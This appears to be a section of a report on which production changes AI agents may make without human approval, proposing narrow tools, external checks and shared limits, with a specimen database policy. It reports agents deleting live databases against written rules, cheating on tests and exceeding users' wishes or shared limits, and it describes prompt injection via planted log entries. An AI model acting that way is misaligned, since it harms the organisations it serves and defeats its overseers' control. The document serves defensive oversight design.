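In each of the Kiro and PocketOS cases and the three smaller reports, a single destructive act caused the harm. No sensible template for pre-approved changes would have covered these acts. Virginia Tech's questionnaire would have ruled out pre-approval because deleting a live environment or database is hard to reverse and affects everyone who uses it. These incidents therefore show agents with access to much more than routine changes, and are not evidence against letting agents make routine ones.

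They also don't show that accumulated changes are harmless. When an agent deletes a database, customers notice at once and the logs show which command did it. Changes that add up, like the shop's connection increases or the insurer's firewall rules, may cause no visible trouble for months. When something does fail, investigators may look no further than whatever triggered it. Journalists are unlikely to hear of such cases, and the organisation itself may not recognise them.

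Faros's later figures suggest another way for small changes to do harm. Incidents per change rose by 14.5 per cent and monthly incidents by 125.4 per cent, so most of the extra incidents came from the greater number of changes. The changes fail separately instead of combining, so this isn't accumulation. Reviewers who looked at one change at a time would see only slightly riskier work, while the engineers on call dealt with more than twice as many incidents.

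Public incidents are a biased sample in other ways too. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells security products for AI agents, collects 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. That is a small number next to the more than three million deployments that agents start each day on Vercel alone, but it doesn't show that agents are very safe, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported and most of those deployments could not have deleted anything important.

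The victims' motives affect what becomes public. A founder who has lost a database has good reason to complain publicly, especially while the hosting company might still recover it. A large company has reason to keep quiet, and the Kiro interruption became news only after employees spoke to a newspaper. Journalists also favour stories about AI. An interruption to Cost Explorer that prompted no customer inquiries would be unlikely to have made the news if an engineer's script had caused it, so AI is probably overrepresented among reports of minor failures. Even so, the forum post about the 400 megabytes of lost backups received no replies.

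Organisations could collect better evidence by adding two fields to their change records, for whether an agent made the change and whether an agent advised it. They could then compare how often people and agents fail at the same standard change on the same kind of system. They would also need to record commands that agents send outside any change request, since those did the most damage at PocketOS.

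## Which production changes can an AI agent be allowed to make without asking?

An AI agent can reasonably make a production change without asking if it uses a tool that makes only that kind of change, and if a program outside the agent limits each use and the total. Raising a database's connection limit by a small step could qualify, but deleting the database could not, however many other tasks the agent had completed safely. The standard change is a useful model for such permissions, but it suits engineers, who work fairly slowly, share one change log and, unlike an agent, don't change overnight when a supplier releases a new version.

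### From a change template to a tool

A written template works because engineers mostly keep to it. The agent at PocketOS reportedly broke written safety rules, so instructions alone are a weak limit. A tool can enforce the template instead. Suppose the shoe shop has an agent look after its database and gives it a small program for raising the connection limit, rather than a login that can run any command. The agent supplies only the new limit, and the program checks it and carries out the steps.

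| Part of the scheme | For an engineer | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Change template | Written steps and limits | A tool that accepts a few values and runs fixed steps |
| Change authority | The people who approved the template | A check outside the model that applies rules people have approved |
| Change log | A record the engineer opens | A record the tool writes, covering all agents and people |
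| Backout plan | Steps for the engineer to follow | A tool that restores the previous setting |
| Withdrawal | A notice that the template is inactive | Revoked permission, so the tool stops working |

The check has to be outside the model because the agent may be mistaken or under an attacker's influence. Agents read tickets, logs and web pages, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore proposes a gateway that holds the credentials for the live system. The agent receives permission to make one exact change, once. If it substitutes a live database for a test one, the gateway blocks the change. The gateway also does not accept the agent's word that somebody has approved a change.

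In He and Yu's tests, 6,560 competing attempts to use 82 permissions produced exactly one successful use of each. However, the target was a simulated system. The gateway can also enforce a bad policy, and when the researchers deliberately wrote a permissive one, it let an undesirable change through.

An agent with an engineer's access and no further limits can do anything the engineer can, which was part of the problem with Amazon's Kiro. The software company Akuity sells a system that gives an agent the permissions of the person who connected it, but a separate policy layer can block sensitive production actions that the person could perform alone, according to *Akuity gives AI agents a governed path into production* (Riley, 2026).

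Microsoft separates the agent from the change more completely in a system that manages network equipment across hundreds of data centres. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026) reports that the system's agents can investigate the core platform and network devices but not alter them. To make a change, an agent calls one of more than 60 "playbooks", which are fixed scripts that people have written, reviewed and tested. The rules also restrict the values in a request, for example by excluding every environment whose name begins with "prod". The researchers recorded no unauthorised writes over eight months. This is good evidence that the permissions held, but it doesn't show that every authorised playbook was the right one to run.

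### Three positions on approval

Some designers want a person to approve every change an agent makes. AWS's DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in customers' cloud systems, became able to make changes on this basis in August 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test of it on a demonstration system. If an operator approves a change and the operation is on a list that AWS maintains, the agent receives temporary credentials for that operation alone. The agent will not delete resources even with approval, because AWS wants operators to do that with their own credentials.

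In the first test, Takayama broke a database connection by removing a firewall rule. The agent proposed a fix, but adding firewall rules was not on the list, so the change didn't go ahead. In the second test, the agent asked to add a missing network route, Takayama pressed "Approve", and the service recovered.

AWS may not keep a person involved in every decision. *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that in December 2026 its chief executive, Matt Garman, explained how agents could work without constant human supervision. He also presented Greenlight, a product for tracking rogue agents, which Moore covers in *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026).

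A middle position is to pre-approve routine actions and send the rest to a person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues for this because one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, a commercial product, can work either way. In "Review" mode it proposes an infrastructure change and waits for approval, and in "Autonomous" mode it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Run modes* advises customers to start in Review, watch for two to four weeks, and then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous.

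This is how a template gains pre-approval, and it has the same weakness as the Texas rule of three successes. A pattern that comes up twice a week would collect eight approvals in four weeks, but even if all eight changes worked, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 31 per cent. Approvals also partly measure the reviewer's habits, so consistent approval doesn't show that the changes consistently succeeded.

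New incident response plans default to Autonomous, although Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so a team that accepts the default gets less oversight than Microsoft advises. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can also run any command in Azure's command-line program that its permissions allow. Switching a "pattern" to Autonomous therefore resembles approving a template that states a purpose but doesn't specify the steps.

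The third position is that automated checks should replace most approvals. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second AI model checks actions that fixed rules haven't already allowed or refused, and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

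### How closely do people check an agent's requests?

Users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93 per cent. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, whether they are Claude Code users or members of a change advisory board.

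Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. An outside firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have caught only six more, for a total of 943.

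The testers were working on somebody else's code, and an engineer protecting their own company's database might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But unfamiliar code doesn't easily explain why the testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some of those rejections must reflect users' preferences rather than any danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. An organisation could therefore ask engineers to approve a few plans a day instead of hundreds of commands. AWS added something similar in December 2026, when its agent began to offer repair plans that an operator runs one stage at a time and can stop or roll back.

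In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For instance, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

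Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is sensible only if they review more carefully than the testers did. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise identifies tired reviewers and rubber-stamping as a systemic risk when people must authorise actions they didn't initiate.

A classifier is useful for varied work such as programming, where nobody can list every safe command beforehand. For a rare or irreversible change, a person should read the plan early enough to reject it. Frequent, reversible changes to a production system are better made through a fixed tool. If the tool has no delete function, the agent can't delete anything with it, even if a reviewer or classifier misses the danger.

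### Does a good record survive a model update?

An agent's track record was built with a particular model version, instructions and tools. If the supplier replaces the model, the agent may behave quite differently under the same name and permissions.

*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) tested 44 model versions from six families on the same 60 programming exercises. In each exercise, an automatic test contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. The agents cheated in 64 per cent of attempts. Differences between versions explained 44 per cent of the variation in cheating, while the exercise and the pressure on the agent together explained 5 per cent. In several families a new version cheated far less than the one before, but one family cheated at high rates throughout.

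Cheating became less common over time, so an update may well make an agent safer. But a team can't assume its next update will, and the exercises were simple programming problems, not production changes. Versions of the same family were moderately similar, so the old version's record is a reason to expect similar behaviour from the new one, but its successes can't be counted as the new version's own.

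Researchers disagree about what should happen after an agent is updated. *Recursive Governance* (2026) has the strictest rule, which requires suspending the agent immediately until it passes a new validation, with no exceptions for the two highest-risk tiers. The approach in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) requires new evidence only for the claims the update affects. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes an approval with an end date and a list of changes that void it sooner, including a new model, new access and new ways of delegating work.

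The narrow tool makes the more selective approach practical. If the shop hasn't changed its tool for raising the connection limit, the tool's record of making the change correctly still applies. The new model has no record of deciding when to use the tool, so the shop needs to test only that decision.

One test is to run the old and new versions on the same past cases and have an engineer examine the cases where they disagree. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes statistical methods of this kind and warns that an update can look small on average while completely changing the answers in one category. The shop should therefore check categories separately, such as cases where a fault is using up the connections.

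Such tests can be cheap. Ozer and colleagues paid 121.99 US dollars for 2,220 attempts, or about 5.5 cents each. At that price, the 299 successes needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent would cost about 16 dollars. Testing on a realistic copy of the shop's database would cost more, and the cases would have to vary. A team could still run the tests before every update and keep the old version in use until the new one passes.

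### Choosing the class and combining steps

An engineer in a hurry can choose a lighter class than a change deserves. An agent can do the same many times a day if the class depends on how it describes its own actions. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes that the software running the agent should assign the class based on the tool and the system it contacts. If the software doesn't recognise an action, it applies the strictest class that could fit. Anthropic takes a related precaution by hiding Claude's own explanations from the classifier that checks its actions, so Claude can't use them to get an action approved.

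Classifying each change correctly doesn't prevent harmful combinations of changes. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a service. An attacker plants a log entry that makes the agent restart the service repeatedly. Each restart is within the agent's permissions, but the service never stays up long enough for anyone to use it.

RATION counts an agent's actions during a task and intervenes when the count exceeds the level that 95 per cent of similar past tasks stayed within. On the hardest of four benchmarks, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent. However, each intervention raises the threshold by half, so after three interventions the threshold is about 3.4 times its original level. The interventions give the agent a chance to reconsider, but they don't cap the total number of actions. RATION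 does treat totals that the user states, such as "at most three emails", as hard limits, and an IT organisation should do the same for production changes.

Two agents can also cause harm together. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three servers and needs two of them. One agent gets approval to take the first server out of use, and another gets approval for the second. Each approval is reasonable while all three servers are running, but together they bring the service down. KedgeFlow's single-use permissions don't prevent this, as He and Yu acknowledge. The tool would have to count the working servers at the moment of each change and refuse the second request. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) also notes that the system, the policy or the evidence may change between approval and action.

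### Three agents and one connection limit

The shop's engineers raised the database's connection limit from 1,000 to 2,144 in eight separate decisions. An agent could make the same increases in a morning. Suppose a fault in the checkout program opens connections and never closes them. When 80 per cent are in use, the agent raises the limit by 10 per cent, and the fault soon uses up the new connections too. If this happens every five minutes, the fifth increase comes 20 minutes after the first and takes the limit past 1,600, the most that the server's memory can support. A quarterly review would come far too late to prevent this.

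Suppose the shop caps the total increase at 25 per cent above the last reviewed limit of 1,000, so the limit can't go above 1,250 without review. One agent can raise it to 1,100 and then to 1,210. A third step would take it to 1,331, so the tool blocks the change and the agent has to ask.

The shop then adds two more agents, one for the website and one for the warehouse. All three can raise the limit, and each has a counter that records only its own increases. Each agent can take two steps, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, which is under 1.25. Together they take six, and 1.1⁶ is about 1.77. The limit reaches 1,772, and the database can run out of memory although every counter shows an increase of only 21 per cent.

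Mohammadi simulated a larger version of this problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and the company could tolerate a total exposure of 250,000 dollars. When a price alert prompted many of them to buy at once, they exceeded the total limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. A shared ledger, which reserved part of the total before each purchase, kept every run within the limit. The simulation assumed how the agents would behave, but it still gives a useful warning. Ten agents stayed within the limit without a ledger, so a small trial would not have revealed the problem.

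Stopping the agents after damage appears works less well. In the same simulation, when an automatic cut-off reacted to losses, they ended slightly over the limit if the loss data arrived instantly and at 2.2 times the limit if it arrived late.

Telling agents the total may not be enough either. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, studied teams of three AI agents that shared a limit of 20 commands. Teams exceeded the limit in all five runs without a visible running count, and in four out of five with one. When the software refused the twenty-first command, no team exceeded it. Five runs per arrangement is a small sample, but the last result is to be expected, since the agents had no way to go over the limit.

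The shop could divide the allowance among the agents instead of having them share it. *Concordat* (2026), a programming system for agents, does this when one agent hands work to another, deducting the second agent's allowance from the first's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative one. Even without such a bug, division would be too restrictive for the connection limit, because splitting 250 extra connections three ways gives each agent 83, which is less than one 10 per cent step.

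A shared count is therefore better here, and the simplest one is the setting itself, because the tool can compare each proposed limit with the last reviewed figure, whoever made the earlier changes. Restarts leave no such figure, so they need a shared log. The tool must also check and change the limit in one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise two agents could both see a limit of 1,100, both pass the check, and each raise it by 10 per cent, taking it to 1,331.

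Buyers should check what a product means by a "budget". In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agents' identities and permissions, the budget is a ceiling written into each permission, but other software has to add up what agents spend.

### Should an agent have an emergency route?

In Malik and colleagues' system, an agent can act only while the person who delegated the work has an active session. They concede that this can be awkward after hours. An agent might detect an attack at 3 a.m. and find a way to stop it before anyone answers the phone, but it couldn't act without that session.

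Emergency changes get the least checking, and an agent allowed to make them would also be deciding whether an emergency existed. An attacker could plant a false log entry to convince it that one did. In Microsoft's network system, only people have "break-glass" access, the last-resort permission to work directly on a device. Agents also cannot start the approval process for high-risk changes, whatever their record.

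That seems the right rule for wider permissions, but the shop could still pre-approve a few easily reversed protective actions as standard changes for emergencies, such as switching off the product-reviews feature for an hour. A program outside the agent would have to confirm the trigger, for example an abnormal number of requests for customers' addresses. For anything else, the agent should call the on-call engineer with a diagnosis and a proposed command. If the engineer needs to exceed a limit, Mohammadi's approach is to grant a separate, recorded exception without raising the ordinary allowance, so the next agent can't treat the exception as spare capacity.

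### A specimen policy for a database-maintenance agent

The following policy is for the shoe shop's main database. Its last reviewed connection limit is 1,000.

| Permitted action | Condition | Limit on each use | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the connection limit | At least 80 per cent of connections are in use, and the number of customers on the site has risen too | 10 per cent of the current limit | 25 per cent above the last reviewed limit |
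| End a stuck query | The query only reads data and has run for over 30 minutes | One query | Five a day |
| Rebuild an index, a structure that speeds up searches | Between 2 and 5 a.m., outside change blackouts, with free disk space of at least twice the index's size | One index of up to 20 GB | One a night |
| Pause the stock report | Less than 10 per cent of the server's memory is free | One hour, after which the report restarts | Twice a day |

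1. The agent may read settings, logs and performance figures freely. It may change the database only through the four tools in the table.
2. No tool deletes or edits data, restores a backup, or changes accounts, permissions, logging or this policy. Nobody can add these powers by approving a request. An engineer who wants such a change makes it with their own login.
3. A program outside the agent checks every request at the moment of the change. For a higher connection limit, it also measures the memory that each connection now uses and requires a fifth of the available memory to remain spare.
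4. The totals cover changes by all agents and people. Each tool writes to the shared log before and after it acts.
5. After each change the agent waits 15 minutes. If errors or delays increase, the tool restores the previous setting where there is one, and the agent stops.
6. A database engineer reviews the whole database after 20 changes, when a request would exceed the 25 per cent cap, or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The engineer sees the last reviewed settings beside the current ones. Only this review resets the count of changes and the reviewed limit.
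7. The permission expires after 90 days. It lapses at once if anyone changes the model version, the agent's instructions, a tool, the database software or the checkout program. The agent may then only propose changes until an engineer has tested it and renewed the permission.
8. The agent must stop and ask if a check refuses two requests in a row, if it can't read a figure it needs, if a person has changed the same setting in the past day, or if the suggestion for the change came from text in a log, ticket or web page.
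9. The agent has no emergency route beyond pausing the stock report. It calls the on-call engineer.

The cap of 1,250 connections leaves a margin below the 1,600 the server can support. The other figures are starting points, and the shop should adjust them once it has records of how often each action fails and how often the agent has to ask.

The policy would stop the faulty checkout program at the first request, because connections would be rising without more customers. It would also catch a new checkout program that needs twice the memory per connection, because the permission would lapse on the day of the release. But in a busy sale, the limit could reach 1,210 at midnight with more customers still arriving. The agent would then have to wake an engineer, and some customers would wait for pages to load until the engineer answered.
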